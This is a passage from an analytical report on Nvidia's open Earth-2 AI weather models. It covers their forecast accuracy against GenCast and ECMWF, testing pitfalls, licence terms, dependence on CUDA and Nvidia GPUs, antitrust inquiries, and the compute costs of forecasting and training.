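| CRPS | 3.3 seconds | Worse for the first two days, better around days 8 to 10 |

Kossaifi and colleagues claim in their abstract that Atlas makes statistically significant gains over GenCast on most variables, which is a fair description of the SI version in the first week of the forecast. Some press reports said Atlas had beaten GenCast on more than 70 variables, but that seems to be a misreading. Nvidia's January post gave "70+" as the number of variables Atlas forecasts, and said it outperformed GenCast on the most common ones. The paper's discussion concentrates on six variables.

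If the released model performs like the one in the paper, a user who downloads Nvidia's faster CRPS version will not get the SI version's lead over GenCast. The SI version, however, takes longer to run than GenCast. GenCast takes 140 seconds for each 12-hour step, so a 15-day forecast takes about 70 minutes on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. By the same calculation, Atlas takes about 94 minutes with SI and just over three minutes with CRPS, although both versions forecast twice as many points in time.

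The models were closer in accuracy on tropical cyclones. The researchers ran 32 members of each model on the 46 storms of 2020 that lasted at least a week. The SI version of Atlas and GenCast predicted the storms' paths about equally well for the first 80 hours, after which Atlas was more accurate. They predicted wind speed equally well for six days, after which Atlas was slightly less accurate. Many more Atlas members than GenCast members predicted Hurricane Eta's eastward turn after it crossed Nicaragua, but the researchers chose that example, so the averages are better evidence.

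Atlas therefore had a modest lead over GenCast, a strong model that was already more than a year old. Kossaifi and colleagues chose GenCast because it was open and used similar training data. They name two newer models they did not test: AIFS, from ECMWF, and FGN, the design behind Google's WeatherNext 2.

### A general-purpose design and a spherical one

Before Atlas, many researchers built their knowledge of the earth and its atmosphere into the structure of their models, as Nvidia did with FourCastNet 3. On a grid of latitude and longitude, cells get narrower towards the poles, and at 80 degrees north they are only about a sixth as wide as at the equator. A network designed for flat pictures has to learn from examples that a storm of a given size covers more cells near the pole, and that the left and right edges of the map meet.

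Bonev and colleagues avoided this by designing FourCastNet 3 for a sphere. The network calculates new values at each point from the values around it, using filters that treat a weather pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs. Local filters cover a small area, while global ones cover the whole earth by breaking the weather map into waves of different lengths, as many conventional models do. The researchers got the best forecasts with four local layers for every global one. They also trained the network on a combination of CRPS and a score for the amount of detail at each scale, to prevent the patchwork that CRPS alone would allow.

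Bonev and colleagues tested FourCastNet 3 on weather from 2020, producing a new 50-member ensemble forecast every 12 hours. It beat ECMWF's ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. Its maps stayed sharp and realistic for up to 60 days, a period over which many AI models' maps blur or fill with spurious small detail. FourCastNet 3 does not predict rain or snow, though Bonev and colleagues planned to add them. Atlas does predict precipitation.

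Kossaifi and colleagues concluded from Atlas that such special designs are unnecessary, and that enlarging a general-purpose transformer is enough to reach the highest accuracy with any of the three methods of supplying randomness. Their forecasts improved consistently during development as they put more computing into the transformer. If they are right, better forecasts will require more of Nvidia's chips.

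Their evidence is weaker than that conclusion. Atlas still needed a specially designed decoder, as the researchers acknowledge, and its CRPS version also trains with a spherical measure of detail. Gupta and colleagues have since run Atlas and FourCastNet 3 from identical starting conditions for 2022, produced by HealDA, Nvidia's data assimilation model. The CRPS results, with geopotential converted to metres of height, were as follows:

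| Variable and day of the forecast | ECMWF's ensemble | FourCastNet 3 | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the 500 hPa surface, day 1 (metres) | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface, day 5 (metres) | 11.7 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| Temperature at about 1.5 km, day 1 (°C) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Temperature at about 1.5 km, day 5 (°C) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Temperature near the surface, day 1 (°C) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
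| Temperature near the surface, day 5 (°C) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

FourCastNet 3 scored slightly better than Atlas on five of the six measures. On these figures, HealDA with FourCastNet 3 is at least as good as HealDA with Atlas, which Nvidia said in January gave the most accurate forecasts of any open system made entirely of AI models. The comparison isn't a full test of the two designs, because it uses a coarse one-degree grid and errors in the starting conditions hide some of the difference between them. Still, there is no sign here that Atlas, the larger, general-purpose model, has made the spherical FourCastNet 3 obsolete.

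### Starting from observations

ECMWF's ensemble did better than both Nvidia models on almost every row of that table, although each of them had beaten it when starting from ERA5. The main reason is the quality of the starting conditions. Gupta and colleagues express the problem in a simple approximation:

*error after t days ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δλ)t)*

Here *λ* is the rate at which errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, and *δλ* is the extra growth that comes from flaws in the forecasting model. Errors roughly double each day, so doubling the starting error shortens the useful forecast by about one day. Most researchers working on AI weather models have tried to reduce *δλ*. HealDA is designed to produce a small starting error without conventional data assimilation.

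HealDA has a separate small neural network for each type of instrument. The network converts each measurement, along with its place, time, height and the satellite's viewing angle, into a short list of numbers. HealDA then averages these lists within each of 49,152 cells of equal area and marks the cells that have no data. Finally, a transformer combines information from the whole globe into one estimate of the atmosphere. HealDA does this in one pass, without the many rounds of calculation that conventional data assimilation needs.

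In the 2022 test, HealDA's estimate of the height of the 500 hPa surface typically differed from ERA5 by about 5 metres. The analysis that ECMWF uses for its own forecasts differed by about half as much. By the doubling rule, forecasts that start from HealDA should be about a day behind ECMWF's, and the results were consistent with this. FourCastNet 3 lost 12 to 18 hours of lead time when it started from HealDA instead of ERA5, and trailed ECMWF's ensemble by less than 24 hours. Its four-day forecast from HealDA was therefore about as accurate as ECMWF's five-day forecast, or slightly better.

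Gupta and colleagues call this loss modest, but they also note that a gain of 24 hours equals about a decade of conventional model development. A national weather service that can get ECMWF's analysis has little reason to accept the loss. HealDA is more attractive to someone who wants to start forecasts at unusual times or doesn't want to depend on a weather centre.

The test also showed that HealDA works with forecasting models that its developers did not adapt to it. Microsoft's Aurora lost about 12 hours, and FengWu, a Chinese model, lost 18 to 24. With each model, errors grew at about the same rate from HealDA as from ERA5. A better version of HealDA could therefore improve all of these forecasts without changes to the models.

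HealDA may be difficult to improve because it has partly memorised its training data. Its errors in large-scale patterns were much smaller for 2021, a year it had trained on, than for 2022. Twenty years of weather contain only about 7,300 days, which provide few independent examples of patterns thousands of kilometres wide. Gupta and colleagues had the network correct an earlier forecast, as conventional systems do, but this improved the starting conditions by only about 10%. They think the best remedy is more training data.

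Because HealDA doesn't use an earlier forecast, it also has no other source of information when observations are missing. Some satellite data were absent from the archive for weeks at a time in 2022, and the error for most variables rose by 5 to 10% during those gaps. HealDA produces only one estimate of the current atmosphere, so every ensemble member starts from the same state and the spread between members is too small in the first days of the forecast.

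### Forecasting storms from images

StormScope, the design behind Earth-2 Nowcasting, works with satellite and radar images and doesn't estimate the full state of the atmosphere. This avoids the delay while a conventional model settles after starting from new observations, which don't quite fit its equations. The delay hardly matters in a global forecast, but a thunderstorm can change completely within hours, before the model has settled.

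*Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations*, by Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (January 2026), describes a version that divides the United States into cells six kilometres wide. It uses radar and eight satellite channels, which cover visible light, clouds and water vapour. Like Atlas-EDM, it is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible next image. One network predicts the satellite image, and another uses that prediction to work out the radar image. The satellite network doesn't need radar, so it can also run alone.

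StormScope forecasts the first two hours from observations alone, producing an image every ten minutes. A separate version forecasts up to 12 hours ahead in hourly steps, and also takes in a small amount of information from the American global weather model, GFS. It needs this because storms drift with the large-scale winds, which a model that covers only one country can't predict for long. StormScope therefore still depends on numerical weather prediction beyond two hours, although Pathak and colleagues say an AI global model could take over this role.

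StormScope was tested against HRRR, the American weather agency NOAA's high-resolution physics-based model, from 360 start times in 2024. The score compared how much of each neighbourhood had rain, so that a storm forecast a few kilometres out of place didn't count as both a false alarm and a miss. StormScope was clearly better for about the first three hours and remained competitive until about the fifth. It also beat an HRRR ensemble on CRPS, a measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts.

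That ensemble was a weak baseline. HRRR normally makes one forecast at a time, so the researchers built an ensemble from its latest run and four older ones. StormScope also overestimated the probability of rain. Pathak and colleagues did not compare it with the best AI systems for radar nowcasting, and did not claim that it beat them in the first two hours. Nvidia went further in its announcement, calling StormScope's predictions the first to outperform physics-based models for short-term precipitation.

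A revised version of the paper, now titled *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, includes a harder test. It compares a newer StormScope, which has three-kilometre cells, with NOAA's Warn-on-Forecast System, a physics-based ensemble for severe storms. The test used 929 forecasts from March to August 2025, each for the next three hours. The researchers scored each forecast by dividing the number of correctly predicted storms, or hits, by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Of the 918 forecasts they could score this way, StormScope did better in 863 (94%), the NOAA system did better in 33, and 22 were ties.

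The researchers made the comparison fairer by first correcting the NOAA system's tendency to predict too much heavy rain. They fitted the correction to 2024 forecasts, not the test data. But this score used only one member from each system, so it did not test much of what an ensemble is for. In a separate check, StormScope's probabilities were better calibrated for the first two hours, but both ensembles had too little spread in the third.

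The paper also compares StormScope with NowcastNet, an earlier AI nowcasting system. For the storm that produced a tornado in St. Louis in May 2025, NowcastNet's forecast from 110 minutes earlier put the storm about 100 kilometres too far west, while StormScope and the NOAA system both placed it well. In another tornado case, StormScope was more accurate overall, but the storm began to look fragmented in its forecast for 90 minutes ahead.

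These are the strongest results for any Earth-2 model, because they come from a comparison with a hard-to-beat physics-based model over a recent year. They apply to the United States, where StormScope could train on data from a dense radar network, and do not show how well the European version works.

### Adding local detail

*Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes CorrDiff, the downscaling model, which the team developed for Taiwan with the island's Central Weather Administration. CorrDiff takes a weather map at 25-kilometre resolution and produces maps of temperature, wind and radar echoes at two-kilometre resolution. The input contains no radar data, so CorrDiff has to infer where it is raining from the other variables.

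The researchers first tried to generate the detailed map directly with a diffusion model, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent images. They then split the task in two:

*detailed map = average map for this input + correction*

In CorrDiff, an ordinary network first predicts the average map, which covers the more predictable effects, such as lower temperatures on mountains. A diffusion model then adds a correction containing less predictable features, such as individual showers. The correction varies less than the complete map, so it is easier to learn. CorrDiff can make an ensemble by producing many different corrections for one input.

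Mardani and colleagues trained CorrDiff on three years of output from Taiwan's regional weather model and tested it on 205 moments in 2021. For temperature, its CRPS (lower is better) was 0.55 degrees, compared with 0.64 for the first network alone and 0.97 for interpolating the coarse map. For radar echoes it was 1.90, compared with 2.51 for the first network. The average of CorrDiff's ensemble was no more accurate than the first network's single map, so the improvement came from showing the range of possible detail.

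That range was still too narrow, so the real value often fell outside it. Typhoons were even harder to model. The coarse map of Typhoon Haikui in September 2023 had no winds above 27 metres per second, while the regional model had winds of up to 50. CorrDiff reached 40, closing a little over half the gap. Its training data included very few typhoons. This is a serious weakness for forecasters in Taiwan, because local detail is most valuable during typhoons.

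The test compared CorrDiff's results with the output of another weather model, which has errors of its own, and used ERA5 as input instead of a forecast. In practice, a user would give CorrDiff a global forecast, and it would add convincing detail to any mistakes in that forecast. CorrDiff also treats each moment separately, so nothing ensures that a shower moves smoothly from one hour to the next.

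CorrDiff's speed is easier to establish, but the figures vary. Mardani and colleagues give two figures for how much faster it is than the regional model, at least 22 times and about 652 times, while Nvidia advertises up to 500 times. They warn that such comparisons are of limited value because the regional model does more and runs on different hardware.

Moving CorrDiff to another region requires detailed local data and new training. NVIDIA Research announced a version for the continental United States in February 2025. *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a version retrained for China and extended from surface weather to conditions higher in the atmosphere. The researchers also changed the first network to predict the difference from an interpolated map, which made training faster and the results more accurate.

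### From past data to live forecasts

All the accuracy figures above come from papers with Nvidia authors. Scientists from NOAA, the research organisation MITRE and Taiwan's weather agency contributed to some of them, which makes careless comparisons less likely. But Nvidia's researchers had a say in which rival models, dates and scores to use. Because the weights are open, anyone can repeat the tests or design different ones. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of Atlas with FourCastNet 3 shows why further testing is worthwhile, even though it was done within Nvidia.

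Even independent tests on past data would give a model an unrealistic advantage if they started from ERA5. ECMWF builds ERA5 in 12-hour blocks, and each estimate can draw on all the observations in its block. The estimate for midnight, Greenwich time, uses observations up to nine o'clock the next morning. Every forecast in the Atlas test started at midnight, so Atlas and GenCast both benefited from nine hours of observations that a live forecaster would not have had. This gave both an advantage in the comparison with ECMWF's ensemble, but it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Gupta and colleagues found that such details can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 hours or more. For their main comparison between HealDA and ERA5, they chose start times at which both used observations from up to three hours ahead.

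A live forecast must start from a weather centre's latest analysis, which differs slightly from ERA5. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest further training on such analyses as a next step for Atlas. Weather centres also sometimes change their systems, which can make a model trained on the old version less accurate. Google continued training its WeatherNext 3 model up to the end of June 2026 to include data from ECMWF's latest upgrade.

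Atlas was trained on data from the years up to 2019, but its users are now forecasting in a warmer climate. Bonev and colleagues tried to allow for a changing climate by finishing FourCastNet 3's training on the most recent years of its training data, 2012 to 2016. A test on 2020 alone can't show whether that was enough, and a single year contains too few of the rarest events to show much about how well the model forecasts them.

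Google tested WeatherNext 3 in closer to real conditions. For six weeks from 1 July 2026, the company compared it with WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's AIFS ensemble, using the data each system had for its live forecasts. It checked some of the results against weather stations and rain gauges, which avoids favouring a model that has learned to imitate a particular analysis. The test included no Nvidia models, and Google warned against reading too much into small differences over such a short period. A similar trial of Atlas would show how much of its lead over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble remains when it has no observations made after the forecast's start time.

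## How open are the models, and do they need Nvidia chips?

Outside researchers can run live trials of Atlas, Nvidia's global forecasting model, because its weights are public and its licence allows research and commercial use. The licence doesn't require an Nvidia chip, but Atlas and several other Earth-2 models depend on software made for Nvidia GPUs. Nobody appears to have published a run of Atlas on other chips.

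### What Nvidia has published

With the weights and some code to run them, a user can make forecasts. Someone who wants to check how Nvidia made a model, or to build a similar one from scratch, also needs the training code and the training data. Many developers of open language models keep their data secret. Weather models are different because most of the data come from public agencies, and for its main models Nvidia has published or pointed to nearly everything:

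| Model | Weights | Code for running it | Code for training it | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Public since January 2026 | Earth2Studio | Nvidia refers users to PhysicsNeMo | ERA5, public |
| StormScope (United States) | Public since January 2026 | Earth2Studio | Nvidia refers users to PhysicsNeMo | American satellite and radar images, public |
| HealDA | Public since March 2026 | Earth2Studio | PhysicsNeMo, with a worked example | ERA5 and NOAA's archive of observations, public |
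| FourCastNet 3 | Public | Earth2Studio and Makani, another Nvidia library | Makani | ERA5, public |
| CorrDiff | Public for some versions, including Taiwan's | Earth2Studio | PhysicsNeMo | Varies by region; for Taiwan, ERA5 and output from the local weather model |

Retraining one of these models is still a large job. NVIDIA's Hugging Face page for Atlas lists 16 terabytes of training data.

The parts are also in different places. Vennemann (2026), in *NVIDIA Earth2Studio and more*, a post to a mailing list for users of open-source mapping software, linked to Hugging Face for Atlas and StormScope, to the PhysicsNeMo documentation for HealDA, and to the documentation of a NIM for CorrDiff. A NIM is a model that Nvidia has packaged with the software needed to run it as a service.

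These packages come on different terms from the open weights. According to NVIDIA's *Earth-2 FourCastNet SFNO*, users can get the NIM for an older FourCastNet model by joining Nvidia's free developer programme or subscribing to AI Enterprise, its paid software suite. The NIM's licence is a proprietary product agreement.

Not every Earth-2 model is open to commercial use either. Nvidia describes one version of DLESyM, which simulates the atmosphere and ocean together, as "for research and development only", though in January it listed DLESyM among its established open models. The Earth2Studio toolkit has an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but Nvidia warns that this licence doesn't cover the other developers' models and data that the toolkit fetches. A company has to check the terms of each before using it.

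### The licence on Atlas

Nvidia released Atlas under its Open Model License, which it had last revised three months earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). The licence is free and worldwide, and it lets users run Atlas commercially, modify it, and sell or give away copies. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence and a short notice crediting Nvidia. Nvidia claims no ownership of the forecasts Atlas produces.

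The licence is "revocable", though not whenever Nvidia likes. A user loses the right to use Atlas by doing any of the following:

- suing anyone on the grounds that the model infringes a copyright or patent;
- removing or weakening a safety guardrail or other technical limit in the model without putting a similar one in its place;
- refusing new terms that Nvidia has introduced to comply with laws or regulations.

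The rule on guardrails probably matters little here. Guardrails are usually filters that stop a chatbot from producing harmful text, and a weather model has no obvious equivalent. Nvidia also seems unlikely to object that a user who adapts Atlas to another company's chip has removed a "technical limitation", because the licence expressly allows modified versions and does not restrict hardware.

New legal terms could be a bigger problem for a foreign government. Users must obey American export controls and sanctions, and disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where Nvidia is based. If the United States restricted the supply of AI models to a country, Nvidia could change the licence, and that country's weather service would have to accept the change or stop using Atlas. Nvidia has no obvious way to switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so it would have to enforce the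 change in court. Still, the licence gives a weather service less independence than the "sovereign" forecasting that Nvidia advertised in January. The service owns its forecasts and its modified versions of Atlas, but Nvidia keeps its rights in the original.

Users also take on the legal risk. Nvidia offers no warranty, and users must protect the company from any third-party claim over their forecasts. If a flood warning based on Atlas came too late and the victims sued Nvidia, the weather service would have to cover the cost. Some public bodies can't easily agree to this, such as American federal agencies, which generally aren't allowed to take on unlimited costs.

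### Open, but not open source

Nvidia called the January models "open-source" as well as open. Programmers usually reserve "open-source" for software that meets the definition of the non-profit Open Source Initiative, which doesn't allow a licence to restrict who uses the software or what they use it for. Nvidia's licence restricts use by requiring users of Atlas to follow the company's Trustworthy AI terms, which are on a separate web page that Nvidia could revise. ScanCode LicenseDB's entry *NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement 2025* puts the licence in the category "Proprietary Free", which means that it costs nothing but isn't open source.

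The Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems in 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People must also be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Open language models often fail this test because their training data is secret. Atlas fails mainly because of its licence. It does well on data, since ERA5 is public and Nvidia has named the years and variables it used.

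In April 2026, NVIDIA introduced a more permissive licence with a confusingly similar name, the Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026). The table compares both licences with Apache 2.0.

| | Open Model License (Atlas) | Open Model Agreement (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 (Earth2Studio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can Nvidia withdraw it? | Yes, in the cases above | No, except after a copyright or patent suit over the model or its output | No, but a patent suit over the software ends the user's patent licence |
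| Rules on use | Trustworthy AI terms; trade law | Trade law | None |
| User covers claims against Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Only for promises the user makes to others, such as a warranty |
| Explicit patent licence | No, but it allows users to make and sell the model | No | Yes |
| Restriction on hardware | None | None | None |

Nvidia could bring Atlas closer to open source by moving it to the April agreement, but in September 2026 the model card still listed the older licence.

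### Was Earth-2 the first?

Open weather models existed before Nvidia announced Earth-2 in January as the "World's First Fully Open, Accelerated Set of Models and Tools for AI Weather". About a year earlier, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had released the weights of *ACE2-ERA5*, a model for simulating the climate, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than Atlas's terms. Nvidia's own toolkit already ran ACE2 and several other developers' models before the announcement, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Earth2Studio*.

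Nvidia's claim is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "set", because Earth-2 covers everything from raw observations to local detail, while the other models in the toolkit each do only part of that work. But HealDA was missing from the set on the day of the announcement. "Fully open" is also too strong, because one model is for research only and the main global model has a proprietary licence. It would be more accurate to call Earth-2 an unusually broad set of free weather models, most of which businesses can use.

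### Which parts need an Nvidia GPU?

Nvidia's model card for Atlas lists three generations of the company's chips as compatible: Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. The list shows what Nvidia supports and isn't a technical limit. It omits the Ada Lovelace generation, even though Nvidia also tested Atlas on a chip from that generation, the L40S.

The card also lists PyTorch, an open-source framework for neural networks, as the software that runs the model. A programmer writes an instruction such as "multiply these two tables of numbers", and PyTorch picks a small program, called a kernel, that does this on the available chip. It has kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs), and an extension for Google's AI processors (TPUs). A model that uses only standard operations can therefore move between these chips with few changes.

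Moving a model to other chips is harder when it needs an unusual operation that relies on a special kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Robey (2025) described what switching to AMD involves in *ML and AI on AMD GPUs*, a talk at the University of Tsukuba. Programs written in a framework such as PyTorch usually need no changes, and AMD has its own equivalents of Nvidia's mathematical libraries. But developers must convert special CUDA kernels with an AMD tool and then tune them for the new chip. Robey was speaking for AMD, which has an interest in making the switch sound easy, but his distinction between framework code and special kernels is a useful guide to Earth-2.

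Atlas has one such special operation in its decoder, the part that restores fine detail. The decoder uses neighbourhood attention, in which each point on the map takes information only from the points around it. On a grid of a million points, comparing every point with every other takes about a trillion comparisons, while comparing each with 100 neighbours takes 100 million. Standard kernels don't handle these overlapping neighbourhoods efficiently, so Atlas and StormScope both rely on NATTEN, an open-source library with kernels for Nvidia GPUs. NATTEN's developers advertise large speed-ups on the H100 and B200, two of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

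According to *Add Atlas example* (pzharrington, 2026), a proposed change to the Earth2Studio code, Atlas could not load its weights if natten or one of several other libraries was missing, and the resulting error message pointed users to the wrong cause. Natten's developers dropped support for AMD GPUs and CPUs in version 0.20. They still include a slower method that uses only PyTorch's own functions, so a determined programmer might get Atlas running on an AMD chip by using that method or replacing natten's operation altogether.

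HealDA instead depends on Nvidia in its data-handling software. NVIDIA's installation guide, *Install*, says all the data assimilation models require two CUDA-dependent libraries, CuPy for calculations on large arrays of numbers and cuDF for handling tables. HealDA needs tables for its long lists of observations. Robey listed CuPy among the software available for AMD GPUs, so cuDF is the more likely obstacle. But both are general tools for handling data, and a programmer could probably replace them without changing what the neural network has learned.

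FourCastNet 3 looks easier to run on non-Nvidia chips. Nvidia recommends a CUDA add-on for one of its libraries "for best performance", which implies that the model can run without the add-on, but more slowly.

The Earth2Studio toolkit is the part that depends least on Nvidia chips. Nvidia says the toolkit has no specific hardware requirements, and in an earlier release its developers removed two libraries from the basic installation "to enable CPU install". The defaults still favour Nvidia. A standard installation now sets up CUDA 13, and Nvidia recommends only its own GPUs. The setup for some other developers' models also favours Nvidia. To run the Chinese models Pangu, FuXi and FengWu through the toolkit, for example, users need the GPU version of another program, which they may have to install manually to match their version of CUDA.

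Training ties users more closely to Nvidia than running a finished model does. Nvidia advertises PhysicsNeMo, its training software, as a library for "maximizing the power of NVIDIA GPUs", and users can spread a job from one GPU to a large cluster with a few lines of code. A weather service that wanted to retrain CorrDiff for its own country on other chips would have to reproduce much of what PhysicsNeMo does. The NIM packages are the most restrictive. Nvidia's *fourcastnet* lists only the company's own chips as compatible with the packaged FourCastNet model, and a user who wants to adapt the software to another chip would do better to start with the open version.

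### Attempts to use other chips

AMD has shown that AI weather models in general don't need Nvidia GPUs. It published instructions for running Google's GenCast and Microsoft's Aurora on its MI300X, a data-centre GPU that competes with the H100. Aurora uses PyTorch, as Atlas does. AMD's *ORBIT-2 based Weather and Climate Downscaling and Downscaled Global Forecasts* does the same for ORBIT-2, a downscaling model that Nvidia also offers through Earth2Studio.

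No one seems to have published a similar test of Atlas, StormScope or HealDA on AMD GPUs, TPUs or CPUs. The lack of published tests doesn't show that the models would fail on that hardware, because they have been public for less than a year and most people who want to try them probably already have access to an Nvidia GPU.

The faster version of Atlas doesn't need a chip as fast as Nvidia's A100 to produce a single forecast. On a chip ten times slower, it would finish a 15-day forecast in about 33 minutes, which is acceptable for one forecast but too slow for an ensemble of thousands. Memory isn't an obstacle either, because Atlas's 4.3 billion weights take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each, and AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes.

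HealDA needs a fast chip even less. In June 2026 Nvidia's developers cut the time HealDA takes to download observations from 49 seconds to 38, and reported that this shortened the whole run by 22%. The run must therefore have taken about 52 seconds before the change, nearly all of it spent downloading data. Even if the remaining few seconds of work took ten times as long on another chip, the starting conditions would be ready in little more than a minute.

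### The lock-in argument

Critics argue that Nvidia's open models keep users on its hardware even though the licences don't require it. A weather service that builds its system with Nvidia's libraries finds it more expensive to switch to other chips. The model's weights are numbers in a file and work the same way on any chip, but the service also has code written with those libraries, staff who know CUDA, and test results from one kind of machine.

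The size of this effect depends on who pays for switching chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weather service would save $20,000 a year by using another company's chips, but would first have to spend $120,000 adapting the software and $30,000 checking that the forecasts were as good as before. The service would need seven and a half years to recover the $150,000, and the chips would probably be out of date by then, so it would stay with Nvidia.

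If ten services shared the cost of adapting the software and each did its own checks, each would pay $42,000 and recover it in just over two years. If AMD adapted the software to win customers, each service would pay only for the checks and recover that cost in 18 months.

The best reply to the lock-in argument is that Atlas's licence lets users read the code, replace the parts that need CUDA, and give the result to anyone. They could not do this with a closed model available only through Nvidia's cloud. AMD has already done the work for several competing models, so it may do the same for Atlas if enough forecasters want it.

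A forecaster could also avoid the problem by choosing a different model. However, AMD noted that when it ran GenCast, Aurora and similar models, their published weights were available only under non-commercial licences. A company that sells forecasts could not have used GenCast's published weights commercially, even though the model was known to run on AMD hardware. It could have used Atlas, but might have needed Nvidia hardware. AIFS may avoid both problems. It relies on another specialised attention library, but Robey lists that library among the software available for AMD GPUs.

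This kind of lock-in can arise without a plan. Nvidia's researchers have plenty of Nvidia GPUs and choose the fastest software for them, as researchers would at any chipmaker. But the company has little reason to spend money on making Atlas run well on AMD's chips, and according to the theory of complements, it would probably lose by doing so. This gives Nvidia a modest advantage, strongest among users who train their own models or can't afford to adapt the software. The advantage will shrink if someone publishes a version that runs well on other chips.

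### What competition authorities are examining

Competition authorities have raised concerns about the software and distribution site that Earth-2 depends on, but none appears to have objected to Earth-2 itself.

France has paid the most attention to CUDA. Its competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined competition in generative AI in *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024). The opinion's summary describes the need for specialised chips as a high barrier to new companies, and mentions Nvidia's GPUs together with CUDA. Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported that the opinion had warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA. French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and the regulator later opened a separate case on the company. The regulator's chief investigator said in July 2026 that the inquiry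 was almost finished, but gave no date for a decision.

The concern applies slightly to Earth-2. If weather scientists write more code that needs CUDA, rival chipmakers must adapt more of it before they can compete for those customers. But the models add very little to the existing CUDA code, and rivals can adapt them more easily because Nvidia has published them.

The US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that officials were asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The department was already investigating Nvidia's deals more widely, and whether it pressured chip buyers, in an inquiry begun under President Biden. Nvidia says Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers,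 according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

Owning the site would give Nvidia little extra control over Atlas. The company already decides whether to publish new versions, and anyone who has the current one may keep it and host copies elsewhere. The purchase could matter more to other developers of weather models, because forecasters use the site to find their models. Nvidia could, for example, rank models that run best on its GPUs higher in search results. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

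## How much demand for chips can weather forecasting create?

Nvidia gains from its free weather models only if they lead people to use more of its chips, and a routine AI forecast uses very few. One H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, could make a national weather service's daily global forecasts in under four hours. Training a model takes far more computing, and physics-based models that run on GPUs could take more still. But weather centres' budgets are very small compared with Nvidia's revenue. Even if every weather supercomputer in the world used the company's chips, those machines would probably account for less than 1% of its sales.

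### The cost of a forecast

Bonev and colleagues reported that FourCastNet 3, Nvidia's global weather model, makes one 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on a single H100 GPU. An ensemble of 50 such forecasts takes 50 minutes, so a weather service that makes a new ensemble four times a day needs the GPU for 200 minutes, or about 14% of the day.

Renting an H100 GPU from a cloud company cost about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the four daily ensembles cost just under $10 a day, or about $3,600 a year. Prices differ depending on how they are measured. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53, which would put the yearly cost at about $3,300 and $4,300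 respectively.

The same forecasts would have cost more than twice as much a few years ago. The H100 price index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would have to run FourCastNet 3 more than three times as fast as an H100 to make the forecast cheaper.

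These calculations assume that a forecaster can rent a GPU for exactly the minutes it needs. In early 2026 that was difficult. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that GPUs for rent at short notice had sold out, partly because of demand from AI companies, and that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A weather service that reserved one H100 for a year at the March price would pay about $20,600 and leave it idle for most of each day.

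A service that wants all 50 members within five minutes needs ten GPUs, even though routine forecasts use them for only 20 minutes a day. The number of chips a forecaster buys therefore depends more on its deadlines than on its average use. ECMWF keeps its own supercomputers partly because its forecasts must run on a strict schedule, with room for faults and urgent reruns, as Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues explained in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (2026). Between forecasts, its researchers use the machines to develop and test new models.

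### The cost of training

Training FourCastNet 3 took much more computing than running it does. Bonev and colleagues trained the model in three stages:

| Stage | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict the weather six hours ahead | 1,024 H100s | 78 | 79,872 |
| Learning to make four such predictions in a row | 512 A100s | 15 | 7,680 |
| Fine-tuning on recent years | 256 H100s | 8 | 2,048 |

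The two H100 stages add up to 81,920 GPU-hours, which would cost about $242,000 at $2.95 an hour. Even at the H100's price, the A100 stage would add only $23,000. The total of about $264,000 covers one successful training run but leaves out failed experiments, salaries and data preparation, which may well have cost more.

In 81,920 hours, an H100 could make about 4.9 million 15-day forecasts, enough for 67 years of routine ensembles at 200 forecasts a day. A weather service that trained its own model would therefore need far more computing for training than for forecasting, unless it made very large ensembles. But it would need most of the GPUs for only a few days, and could rent them.

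Nvidia's strategy of releasing free weights can reduce demand for its chips. A weather service that downloads finished weights can skip training a model from scratch, the most computing-intensive part of the process. If it repeats only a fine-tuning stage like FourCastNet 3's, the GPUs cost about $6,000. Nvidia loses demand if the service would otherwise have trained its own model on Nvidia GPUs, but it loses little if the service could never have afforded to develop one.

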